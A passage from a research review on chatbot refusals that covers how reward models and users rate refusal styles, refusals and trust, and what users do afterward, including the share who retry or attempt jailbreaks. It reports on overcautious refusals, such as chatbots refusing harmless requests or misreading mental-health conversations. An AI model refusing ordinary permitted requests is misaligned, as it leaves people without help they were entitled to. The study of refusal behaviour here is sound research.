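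The user's motive strongly affected how most of the scorers ranked the responses. For neutral requests, they gave higher scores to answering when the user meant well, and to direct and explained refusals when the user did not. Their rankings differed for requests that sounded harmful, and two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Partial compliance, the refusal that participants liked best, often ranked last among the refusals.

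Zheng and colleagues also checked how nine language models responded to the same requests. Partial compliance was rare. GPT-4o and its relatives used direct refusals the most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect. The researchers think the reward models partly explain this pattern, since training with them would push a chatbot away from partial answers. That is plausible, but they did not train any chatbots in the experiment, and the companies behind the commercial models may use quite different reward models.

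*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but it found no such gap for technical refusals. A developer who tests a new refusal style only with an AI judge may therefore overestimate how much users will like it.

Zheng and colleagues describe the gap between reward models and users as a misalignment that developers should correct. Correcting it is sensible when the choice is between a blunt refusal and a considerate one, but would be a mistake when the choice is whether to refuse at all. Once a user has revealed a plan to blackmail somebody, a reward model that scores refusal higher is closer to what safety requires than the participants were.

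### Why preference is not a measure of safety

Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious. For these requests, the coefficients add up to a satisfaction rating about three points higher for a full answer than for a direct refusal, and more than one point higher than for partial compliance. Participants also rated full compliance with malicious requests as more ethically appropriate, given the stated motive, than every type of refusal, by about 0.6 to 1.7 points.

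This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content, so a participant who planned to offend people received ordinary classic jokes. The request did not reveal the plan, and many participants may have thought that a chatbot should take an innocent question at face value. Even so, developers cannot use the ratings to decide when to refuse, because the policy that would maximize satisfaction in this experiment is to answer everyone, including the people who said they wanted to do harm.

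Satisfaction scores also reflect only the opinion of the person who asks. In the tenant's case, the former landlord has an interest in whether the chatbot gives out a home address, but doesn't fill in the survey or vote in Chatbot Arena. Neither does the phone owner whose messages a malicious user wants to expose. When an answer would mainly harm someone outside the conversation, a high rating from the user may even be a sign that the refusal failed.

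Providers cannot ignore preferences, however, because users can switch to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled people's choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. The study covers whether models refuse, not how they word refusals, but it suggests that refusals lose providers business and so give them a motive to refuse less often than safety requires.

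User ratings are most useful after a developer has decided, on other grounds, to refuse a request. For example, a developer who has decided that a chatbot won't give tenants their landlord's address can reasonably choose the wording that frustrates tenants least. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives only a general answer, fits this approach only if the developer also checks what that answer reveals.

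Users who like a refusal may still repeat their request. A tenant who asks for an address and receives general advice about leases may not realize that the chatbot has refused, and may rate the answer highly and then ask for the address again. Another tenant may be offended by a refusal that gives a moral reason, give it the lowest score and leave the chat for good.

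## How do refusals affect trust in the system?

People can dislike a refusal and still trust the chatbot that gave it. Their trust depends on what they infer from the refusal about the rest of the system.

Users who are refused could infer that the chatbot is cautious, that it isn't very capable, or that somebody else controls it. For example, a tenant might ask for their landlord's address, be refused, and then ask how long a landlord may keep a deposit. If the refusal seemed cautious, the tenant may trust the new answer more, reasoning that the chatbot would have declined if it were unsure. If the refusal seemed incompetent, the tenant will probably check the answer elsewhere. If the tenant suspects that a company is behind the refusal, they may wonder whose interests the company is protecting.

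The wording of a refusal presumably influences why the user thinks the system refused. For example, saying that the system lacks access suggests that it is unable to help, while citing a guideline draws attention to whoever wrote it. But most of the relevant experiments concern missing information or mistakes, so their results apply only loosely to refusals made for safety.

### Two or four refusals in eighteen answers

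Nahar and colleagues examined how users react when a chatbot refuses more or less often. In February 2026 they recruited 599 adults in the United States, who each read 18 questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it, and a response to each. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and displayed them as if a chatbot were typing. Half of the responses that weren't refusals were correct, and the other half were hallucinations, which are plausible but false.

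One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. Four refusals amounted to a rate of 22 per cent, close to the 23 per cent of harmless requests that one model refused in an earlier test. Some participants read only "I'm unable to answer that question." Others also read a reason, either insufficient or conflicting information. No refusal mentioned a harm, a rule or a policy.

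Participants rated their satisfaction with every response, and the accuracy of every response that wasn't a refusal. At the end they evaluated the system as a whole on 13 items, including how trustworthy, believable and reliable it was, how likable and useful it was, and whether they intended to use it again. All the scores below are on five-point scales. (The overall evaluations are estimates for a participant with an average dislike of uncertainty.)

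| Refusals seen | Satisfaction with refusals | Rated accuracy of correct answers | Rated accuracy of false answers | Overall evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.35 |
| Two, unexplained | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.30 |
| Two, explained | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.32 |
| Four, unexplained | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.21 |
| Four, explained | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 | 3.22 |

Without an explanation, satisfaction with refusals was equally low whether they were infrequent (1.23) or frequent (1.24). An explanation raised satisfaction to 1.91 when refusals were infrequent, but the rise to 1.41 when they were frequent was not statistically significant.

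Repeated wording, as well as the frequency of refusals, may be why explanations lost their effect. Participants who saw four explained refusals read each of the two reasons twice, in the same words, so the reasons may have begun to look like stock phrases. A chatbot that refused just as often but gave a specific reason each time might do better. At both refusal rates, though, participants who received explanations ended the session with a less negative view of AI refusals in general.

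Even explained refusals scored far lower for satisfaction than false answers, which averaged about 3.0. People rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the correct ones, so they were not simply fooled. They seem to have valued getting any answer at all.

### Lower satisfaction, similar evaluations

Frequent refusals lowered people's average satisfaction over the session considerably. For the group that saw four unexplained refusals, the mean ratings for correct answers, false answers and refusals combine as follows:

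(7 × 3.75 + 7 × 3.03 + 4 × 1.24) / 18 ≈ 2.91

The group without refusals averaged 3.38, almost half a point more. Yet the overall evaluations of the five groups did not differ significantly. The system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Refusals at these rates may therefore reduce goodwill slightly, but are unlikely to reduce it much.

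This is fairly good evidence that users can dislike refusals without turning against the system. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the score mixes trust with warmth, usefulness and intention to return. Nahar and colleagues averaged the 13 items because people answered them all in much the same way. They didn't observe whether anyone relied on the system's advice. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions, so they lost little when the system refused.

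Participants with a strong need for cognitive closure (a preference for definite answers over open questions) did prefer the system that never refused, rating it 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also less able to tell correct answers from false ones. A developer who reduced refusals to please these users would expose them to more errors that they are less able to notice.

### Do refusals make other answers more credible?

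Refusals did not give people more faith in the answers the system did provide. They rated those answers as about equally accurate, and the system as about equally confident in them, whether it never refused or refused two or four times. When it refused a question, they rated its confidence about 46 points lower on a 100-point scale. They apparently took a refusal as a sign that the system was unsure about that question, but not as a sign of how carefully it had answered the others.

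But participants would have been wrong to draw the more favourable conclusion, because the refusals replaced correct and false answers equally, leaving half of the remaining answers false in every group. If a system would get nine of 18 questions right and declines four it would have got wrong, nine of its 14 answers are correct, or 64 per cent. In the experiment, the system that refused four times gave seven correct answers out of 14. The study therefore shows that people don't automatically give a system credit for refusing. It cannot show whether they would come to trust a system whose refusals did prevent errors, especially over weeks of use.

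When a chatbot says it can't find enough information about washing chicken, users learn something about its knowledge. A safety refusal is different, because a chatbot that won't give out a home address may still know it. A tenant who gets that refusal learns nothing from it about how much the chatbot knows about deposits, but may learn something about the principles of the chatbot or its developer.

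### When the refusal is plainly right

A refusal can increase trust if people see that it was correct. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 volunteers at two US Navy centres to compare two imaginary warehouse robots. A worker told each robot to put a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and did it. The other apologized and said it couldn't, because blocking the exit would violate safety regulations.

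Participants trusted the refusing robot more on every scale in the study. On a seven-point measure of willingness to rely on the robot, it scored 4.38, against 2.86 for the obedient one. They rated it higher for performance and morality but considered it slightly less predictable. They were about equally keen to be able to monitor each robot's decisions.

These results probably differ from Nahar's because participants knew about the emergency exit, saw both robots side by side and were not themselves waiting for the pallet. Chatbot users, by contrast, often want the answer and may not see any danger in it. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test unwarranted refusals, but they suspect that these could reduce trust in a robot more than warranted refusals increase it.

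The refusal in this experiment also cited a rule and named the danger in the same sentence, so participants may have trusted the robot for following regulations, for keeping an exit clear, or for both. A refusal that mentioned only "safety regulations" could have made the robot seem to be simply obeying a different authority.

### What the stated reason implies

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* that the reason a speaker gives for refusing also implies something about what the speaker leaves unsaid. In their example, someone who wants to guess the password to a colleague's laptop asks a robot to fetch the backpack it is in. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would have helped. If it objects only to breaking into the laptop, people may assume that it could have lifted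 the bag.

The researchers varied how wrong and how difficult a command was, from pushing an empty cup onto a woman to throwing hot coffee at her, and asked participants to choose how the robot should decline. The participants' choices suggest that a robot should always give the moral reason, whether or not it also mentions its physical limits. The study measured preference rather than trust, but the argument applies to trust as well. "I don't have access to address records" may be inoffensive, but it leaves open whether the chatbot would hand over someone's address if it had the records.

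An earlier robot experiment by Malle and Phillips comes closer to comparing how different reasons affect trust. According to Hanson and colleagues, the robots faced moral dilemmas in which both acting and not acting could violate a norm. Justifying the decision by a moral principle preserved trust and reduced blame, but correctly explaining what caused it did not.

A policy-based refusal could resemble either, depending on whether it presents the rule as a constraint or as a good rule. If people hear only a constraint, the refusal may do little to increase trust, so it may help to explain what the rule protects, as the warehouse robot did.

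### Apologies that accept or shift blame

Research on apologies offers indirect evidence about blaming an outside cause, an idea from attribution theory. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021) had 193 people play a stock market game with an AI adviser. Over 40 investment choices, the adviser built up trust and then damaged it. It then apologized, either taking the blame itself or blaming an outside cause.

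In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), a human-like adviser repaired trust better by accepting the blame. A machine-like adviser did better by accepting part of the blame and attributing the rest to an outside cause, such as an abnormality in the environment. The human-like adviser had a picture of a person and called itself "I", while the machine-like one had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm.

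*I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) reports a similar game with 150 players. Trust fell less when the adviser blamed an outside cause for its mistake, and recovered most when people also regarded AI as unable to improve. This makes sense because a machine that admits a fault but cannot learn from it is likely to repeat it.

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) found a different pattern in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, which showed 512 people in China a conversation in which an AI doctor gave doubtful advice about fish oil. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale and recovered only to 3.88 after the doctor apologized. Trust after the apology was slightly higher if the doctor blamed its own retrieval of inaccurate information (3.99) than if it blamed an outside cause (3.77).

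The doctor's appearance had the opposite effect to the one in the stock market game. In an ordinary ChatGPT window, accepting blame led to more trust than shifting it (3.96 versus 3.49). When the doctor had human features, the two apologies led to almost equal trust (4.01 and 4.06). But in this experiment, the apology that shifted blame put it on the patient, for supposedly providing too little information. People may react differently to being blamed themselves than to hearing that the market behaved oddly.

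Mahmood and colleagues likewise found that shifting blame can backfire. Their 37 participants used simulated voice assistants that confused words that sound the same, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and then corrected the order. Participants found assistants that seriously apologized and accepted the blame more intelligent and likable than those that blamed others. They would even rather reuse an assistant that didn't apologize than one that apologized without accepting blame.

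*Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes two further studies that favour accepting blame for failures of competence or logic. In one, the robot blamed either its own timidity about asking questions or someone's ambiguous phrasing of the question, so the outside cause was again partly a person's fault.

Other experiments suggest that regret and explanation, as well as blame, affect how well trust recovers. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent added an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* compares apologies, denials, explanations and promises to improve from a robot that had loaded the wrong boxes. Explanations did the most to restore people's belief in the robot's integrity.

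These results may not apply to refusals, although a policy-based refusal also attributes the outcome to something outside the chatbot. Most chatbots call themselves "I", which is human-like by Kim and Song's criteria and would favour a refusal that takes responsibility, such as "I won't share that." The AI doctor results give no reason to prefer that wording. More fundamentally, every one of these apologies followed a mistake. A chatbot that correctly withholds a home address has nothing to repair, and if it expresses deep regret, the tenant may conclude that the refusal was wrong. The decline of apologies in recent models' refusals therefore need not have reduced trust in those models.

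A guideline is also a cause outside the chatbot that a company chose, and customers do seem to hold a company more responsible when its machine fails. In the service-robot experiment *Users taking the blame?*, participants rated the firm's responsibility at 5.66 after a failure and 4.61 after a success. They rated the robot's responsibility at 5.03 after a failure and 4.63 after a success, a difference that was not significant. A user who is told about a guideline could therefore keep trusting the chatbot's knowledge while losing trust in its maker, and a single survey question about "the AI" would not distinguish the two.

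### Refusals in mental health conversations

Trust matters more when users have confided in a chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people in the United States who use chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten professionals and six users. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced refusals.

The survey participants also rated refusals that the researchers had collected from news reports and Reddit. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Participants rated the long-term effects more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). Bad experiences are more likely to reach the news and Reddit, so these averages are a poor guide to refusals in general. The six interviews with users are better evidence of how a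 refusal can damage trust, though not of how often it does.

The damage to trust depended partly on what users had expected before the refusal. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles about such friendships and hearing about other people's wonderful conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry and felt he was losing a friend. Another man knew he was dealing with a machine but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online conflict.

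Users disliked being misunderstood when a chatbot refused them. One user asked about a prayer ritual, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. Another remarked that a single drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. It no longer seemed to be on his side, so he began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it. He trusted its discretion less, which is different from doubting the accuracy of its answers.

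Users described blunt refusals as shaming, and one called them "corporate" because they sounded so different from the rest of the conversation. Her comment is the clearest sign in these interviews that a refusal can make users notice the company behind the chatbot. Noticing the company did not reassure her, since she compared the experience to institutional carelessness.

Gentler refusals could be worse for trust in the long run. One woman said that a change of subject may feel kinder to newcomers, but that she had learned to recognize the stock language in paragraphs that seemed supportive. She felt that it contaminated the voice she relied on, and preferred a blunt refusal because she could at least tell when she was being refused. Zheng and colleagues found that people dislike partial compliance least, but their participants saw each kind of refusal once. A regular user has time to notice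 disguised refusals and may then start to doubt ordinary answers too.

Users preferred refusals that named the system's limits to ones that implied the user had done something wrong. The same woman liked a message from Replika, a companion app, saying that it was still learning how to talk about the topic. The robot experiment found a preference for moral reasons, but the commands there were plainly wrong, while these users were talking about grief, ageing or religion and had nothing to be ashamed of. A moral reason probably helps trust only if the user can accept that the request was a bad one.

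Many refusals ended by recommending professional help, which some people found useful and others alienating. The man who had lost his "friend" later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him elsewhere, and added that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The man who had mentioned his drinking felt infantilized by the advice to see a doctor because he didn't need a computer to tell him that. A third user avoided the crisis line because she feared for her privacy and knew a call could bring the police to her door. Professionals generally supported these referrals because they thought it too risky to let a chatbot handle a crisis, but one worried that giving only a phone number could feel like the chatbot hanging up.

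Some users later accepted the refusal, and one moved to a rival chatbot. Professionals noticed that nothing in these conversations repaired the relationship. One professional described having to report a client's suicidal intentions, which clients often experience as a breach of trust. A therapist can acknowledge the client's anger and rebuild trust over time, whereas the chatbots in these accounts either carried on or stopped.

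Therapists also work under rules they did not write. One of the professionals tells all her patients at the outset that she is a mandated reporter and must act if she believes someone may kill themselves, so they know the rule before they decide what to tell her. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early too. Tang and colleagues did not test whether this would preserve trust, but it is plausible that people resent a rule less if they know about it before they confide in the chatbot.

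## What do users do after a chatbot refuses?

When a chatbot refuses a request, most users write nothing more in that conversation. Those who do write again usually ask for the same thing. Some users who seem to have given up ask again in a new conversation, so it is easy to underestimate how many persist. Much less is known about whether the wording of the refusal affects what users do next, because studies that follow users after a refusal seldom record what the refusal said.

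### Staying or leaving

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often refusals end conversations, using logs of 15 models from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. WildChat is a public collection of 4.8 million conversations from users who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so a simple comparison of refused and answered requests is misleading. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. The adjustment relies on the partial randomness of models' outputs, which means the same request may get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo open with an identical request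 for a story based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotizes another. The model refused nine times and complied once.

Kireyev had enough data to analyse 13 samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send a second message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Across all 13, users sent another message after about 3,000 of some 22,000 refusals, or 14 per cent. Many of those who left would have done so anyway. In the largest sample, 14 per cent continued after GPT-4 Turbo refused, and the figures imply that about 28 per cent would have continued if it had answered.

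But Kireyev counted only messages in the same conversation, so some of the users who appear to have left may have asked again elsewhere. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question about a war game twice in one month, abandoned the conversation in which it refused and continued the one in which it answered. In three of the largest samples, both requests in about four fifths of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address, so presumably from the same person.

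### The next message

An AI judge sorted the messages users sent after a refusal and a sample of those they sent after an answer. The percentages exclude empty messages.

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates to a jailbreak attempt | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without trying again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
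| Thanks, closing or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

For conversations where the chatbot answered, the first row includes ordinary refinements, such as asking for a shorter version. Users have nothing to refine after a refusal, so the row doesn't show that refusals make people less persistent.

The share of jailbreak attempts is three times as high after a refusal, but fewer people are still there to make one. A rough calculation for GPT-4 Turbo, using the shares in the table, gives the number of attempts per 100 conversations:

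after a refusal: 14.1 × 0.195 ≈ 2.7

after an answer: 27.5 × 0.065 ≈ 1.8

By this estimate, a refusal raises the number of immediate jailbreak attempts by about half rather than tripling it. The true figure could be quite different, because the shares combine data from all the models and the answered requests were less risky on average.

A few determined users can also distort an average. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, users seemed 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Empty messages made up 41 per cent of follow-ups in this sample, but at most 5.5 per cent in any other. When Kireyev matched refused requests only with requests from other users, the increase fell to 2 points. The rest seems to have come from people who kept sending the same prompts.

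### How often people retry anyway

Users often repeat or revise requests even when a chatbot hasn't refused them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in a version of WildChat with about a million conversations. They found that 4.77 per cent of all messages repeated a request without adding anything, and 26.51 per cent were further attempts that included some feedback or clarification.

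These percentages understate how common retries are, because 27.07 per cent of the messages opened a conversation and so could not be retries. The shares of follow-up messages are:

plain repeats: 4.77 / (100 − 27.07) ≈ 6.5%

retries with feedback: 26.51 / (100 − 27.07) ≈ 36.3%

More than two in five follow-ups were therefore retries of some kind. The true share may be higher, because a substantially reworded request counted as a new one.

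Refusals can explain only a small part of user dissatisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts them at about 2.5 per cent of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1 per cent in WildChat. It also found that refusals were no more common before negative feedback than before positive feedback or at random points in a conversation. This seems to conflict with Kireyev's finding that complaints are eight times as common after a refusal. But a sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about 25 refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and fewer than ten in WildChat, too few to detect a difference unless it was very large. Most dissatisfied users are probably reacting to a poor answer, even if refusals are unusually annoying.

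### Retries in a new conversation

Logs usually record each conversation separately. If the tenant asks for the landlord's address, closes the window and asks again in a new one, the log contains two short conversations and no visible retry.

Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found a way to connect such messages. They studied how people revise prompts for stories, using 275,635 story prompts from WildChat. To decide whether two prompts were versions of the same one, they compared the three-word sequences in their opening passages:

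similarity = sequences found in both prompts / sequences found in either prompt

For example, "write a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper" and "write a story about a lonely night watchman" contain six sequences each. They share four of a total of eight different ones, so their similarity is 0.5, just enough to put them in the same group. (The real prompts were longer, with a median of 114 words.)

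The researchers then arranged each group as an edit tree. The earliest prompt is the root, and each later prompt branches off the earlier one it most resembles. If a user changes the lighthouse keeper's name, then returns to the original and changes the setting, the tree has two branches. Of the 24,291 trees with at least two prompts, half had no more than three prompts, but the largest had 1,811.

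In 94.2 per cent of cases, a prompt was in a different conversation from the one it was based on. Studying each conversation separately would therefore miss nearly all of this editing. People revising stories may be especially likely to open a new conversation, since each version has to be written from scratch, so the percentage could be lower for a question about an address.

Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17 per cent repeated the same text within two hours, with at most trivial changes, compared with 8 per cent of those that followed other responses. The comparison is between prompts from the same users, so stubborn people meeting more refusals can't explain the difference. However, the requests differed, and people may care more about the ones that models refuse.

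The 17 per cent is a share of the prompts that followed a refusal, so it leaves out users who stopped. It counts only prompts resent unchanged, so it also leaves out users who reworded theirs. It therefore doesn't mean that 17 per cent of refusals lead to another attempt. Resends sometimes got an answer, which can reward persistence whatever the refusal said.

A long series of edits is poor evidence that a user is fighting refusals. Trees with sexually explicit or similar content were 1.78 times as large as other trees by the same users, and models refused 23 per cent of explicit prompts but only 1.9 per cent of others. But even among trees without any refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. Many of these users apparently just wanted more versions of the story.

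### Jailbreak attempts that come first

Deshmukh and colleagues also looked for the first jailbreak attempt in each tree that had one. In 83.1 per cent of these trees, it was the root prompt, so no refusal in that chain of edits came before it. They conclude that jailbreaking is usually a strategy people adopt from the start. In the other 16.9 per cent, the first attempt came later, though not necessarily right after a refusal.

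The true share of unprompted attempts may be lower than 83.1 per cent. If a user thoroughly rewrites a refused prompt, the new version may be too different from the old one to join its tree. It would then become the root of another tree, and the analysis would miss the refusal that provoked it. The AI model that labelled the prompts also made mistakes.

A jailbreak attempt that comes before any refusal in a conversation may still be a reaction to refusals the user remembers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chat logs, reports that within a few encounters students could tell when ChatGPT was likely to cite a limitation and roughly how it would word it. Someone with that experience may try to prevent a refusal, so the wording of many earlier refusals might have contributed to the attempt.

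WildChat has other limits as a guide to ordinary users. It gave people free access without an account in return for making their chats public, which may have attracted enthusiasts and people who wanted to send forbidden prompts without being identified. Explicit content appeared in 43.5 per cent of the story prompts. Its models were also older, starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models more often give a reason for refusing, so their users may react differently.

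### What British users report

A survey can include people who would never use a public research chatbot. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults chosen to represent the UK population, then surveyed those who used a chatbot at least weekly and kept 906 responses (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025).

The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Of the 834 people in the published counts for this question, 483 had never met a refusal, 186 had met one and 165 had met several. The survey then asked those who had met a refusal whether they had ever tried to get the output anyway. The paper describes the proportion who had tried as a fourth, 28 per cent and nearly a third. It calculates some percentages from the 834 and others from the full 906, so the counts are easier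 to compare.

| | People | Share of all 906 | Share of the 834 | Share of the 351 who had met a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had met a refusal | 351 | 38.7% | 42.1% | – |
| Had tried to get the refused output | 231 | 25.5% | 27.7% | 65.8% |

About a quarter of regular users, and two thirds of those who had met a refusal, had tried to get something a chatbot refused. The second figure is more relevant to how people respond to refusals, because the first includes people who had never met one.

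The survey's two thirds is far more than the 14 per cent of conversations that continued in Kireyev's logs. One reason is that the survey asked whether people had ever tried. Someone who persists after one refusal in ten has a 65 per cent chance of persisting at least once in ten refusals (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This can't fully explain the gap, because about half of the group remembered only one refusal. Even if all 165 people who remembered several refusals had tried, at least 66 of the 186 who remembered just one (35 per cent) must have tried too. People may also forget the refusals they accepted, and the survey would include attempts made in a new conversation or on another day.

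Grosse and Ebert call all these attempts jailbreaking, but their question would also cover a user who only explained what they meant. One participant had been writing a book with a gory scene. Another wrote that the chatbot had misinterpreted the input and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Neither case sounds like an attack, and the researchers suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description.

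Participants gave three main motives, in almost equal numbers: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted the information. Each is a little over half of the 231 who had tried, because many people had more than one motive. (The paper counts 191 people with one motive, 65 with two and 38 with all three. That makes 294, so at least one of these counts must be wrong.)

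Different refusals might work for people with these different motives. Someone who wants information may be satisfied with another source. Someone testing whether the chatbot will give in has little use for an alternative, and the refusal may be what makes the testing interesting.

Men were more likely than women to have tried to get refused output. Women made up 42 per cent of the sample but only 26 per cent of those who had tried. People who considered themselves skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. However, neither gender nor self-rated skill predicted attempts in a regression that included several characteristics together, so the survey doesn't identify a typical jailbreaker.

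Survey respondents most often said they had recognized the refusal because the chatbot showed its policy or terms of use (199 people), followed by the chatbot continually failing to provide the information (159) and an error message (47). Another 25 wrote that the chatbot had said it couldn't do the task or give the answer. The policy answer came from 57 per cent of those who had met a refusal, but the paper reports it as 22 per cent because it uses all 906 users as the base.

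This doesn't show that more than half of refusals cited a rule. The question gave the example of a chatbot saying it was "not allowed to answer", which may have led people to remember refusals of that kind, and the answer options did not include a moral reason. The same respondents said how they had recognized a refusal and whether they had tried to get around one, but the paper doesn't report whether the two were related.

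### Challenges, complaints and questions

Counting retries reveals little about how people address a chatbot that has failed to help them. Conversation analysts have studied this turn by turn, mostly after chatbot mistakes. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 WildChat conversations in which users pursued an error over several messages, and identified four things those users did.

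Some users contradicted the chatbot with what they knew, and some tested it by asking for facts they already had. Others suggested a cause and asked the chatbot to confirm it, such as whether it had made something up or deceived them. Some complained. In the conversation that gave the thesis its title, a user wanted the driver page for a laptop and kept getting wrong links. The user first reported the mistake and suggested trying the manufacturer's Japanese site. When that failed too, the user gave up and told the chatbot how disappointing it was, calling it both "a robot" and "mister".

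Users might reply to a refusal much as they do to an error. The tenant might point out that the address is in a public register, ask whether a company has forbidden the chatbot to share it, or complain that the chatbot is useless. Only some of these replies would count as persistence. A complaint may end the conversation, while asking about the reason may show curiosity or start an argument. Users usually know the chatbot is wrong when it makes an error, but after a refusal they may suspect that it is right.

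Users may also rephrase a request because they don't realize the chatbot objected to the request itself. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, found that non-expert users struggle to understand what these systems can do. The strategies in the conversations included rephrasing and negative feedback. A user who thinks "I can't help with that" means the chatbot didn't understand would naturally try clearer words.

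The students' logs contain two reactions to ChatGPT saying it couldn't do something. One student asked it a job interview question about why it was qualified to be a community assistant in a residential building. It replied that as an AI language model it had no personal qualifications, and the student lost two turns but nothing more. Another student asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book. ChatGPT said it couldn't see the images, and the student replied "dumbass" and left. An accurate, inoffensive reason evidently doesn't guarantee a polite response, though it didn't prompt this student to try again.

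### Does the wording affect the next message?

In the log analysis that comes closest to answering this question, Kireyev compared GPT-4 Turbo refusals shorter and longer than the median of 349 characters. Short refusals made users 16.6 percentage points less likely to send another message (uncertainty range 8.0 to 25.2), and long ones made them 9.6 points less likely (4.5 to 14.6). The ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

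The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose median refusal was only 62 characters long. Short refusals seemed to raise the chance of another message by 14.3 percentage points, while long ones made almost no difference, but neither effect was statistically significant. A short refusal may lead some people to leave and others to try again. Or the two models may simply have had different users.

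Length is only a crude measure of wording, as in Pasch's analysis of votes. A user who continues the conversation after a long refusal may have accepted an alternative it offered. Kireyev did not report separately what people wrote after long and short refusals, and says that the method does not distinguish the act of refusing from its wording.

Small studies suggest that tone affects how users respond to a refusal. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examines refusals meant to help creative writers think for themselves. These refusals made some of the 22 participants willing to reflect and others eager to bypass the refusal, for example by using a different AI system. Their acceptance depended partly on how positive the tone was and whether the language was personal or figurative. It also depended on the situation and on how they saw their relationship with the AI, so no single style suited everyone.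 If a user switched to another system, the first system's logs would show only that the user had left, which is another reason to doubt that users who stop replying have accepted the refusal.

Repeating a refusal may also affect what users do next. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which concerns emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, describes how repeating a refusal word for word stalls the conversation, and the user either escalates or stops. It recommends following a refusal by acknowledging the user's point of view or offering a positive next step. This is plausible, since people rarely repeat the same sentence when they refuse each other, but the finding is about repetition and doesn't show which reason to give in the first refusal.

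None of these studies compares what users do after a refusal that cites a rule with what they do after one that names a harm. Researchers could use the existing logs to make this comparison by labeling the reason in each refusal, as Li and colleagues did, and using Kireyev's approach to find near-identical requests that the same model refused for different stated reasons. They would also need to follow users into new conversations, because otherwise the wording that led the most users to leave and try again elsewhere could appear to be the most effective.

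## Do explained denials change behaviour on websites, in customer service and with robots?

People who are told why a website removed their post tend to break fewer rules afterwards. It is less certain that the explanation causes the change, and the studies seldom compare one kind of reason with another. Unlike most chatbot research, however, they include a record of what people did next. On Reddit, for example, volunteer moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and sometimes tell the author why. Researchers can then look at the author's later posts.

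Removing a post differs somewhat from refusing a request. A moderator removes something already written and hopes the author's next post will be better, whereas the tenant who wants the landlord's address has done nothing yet and still wants it after the refusal. Moderators can also ban people who keep breaking the rules. A chatbot usually just refuses again, although its developer may suspend the account. Some of the improvement on Reddit may therefore come from fear of a ban, and few chatbot users think about being banned.

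### Explained removals on Reddit

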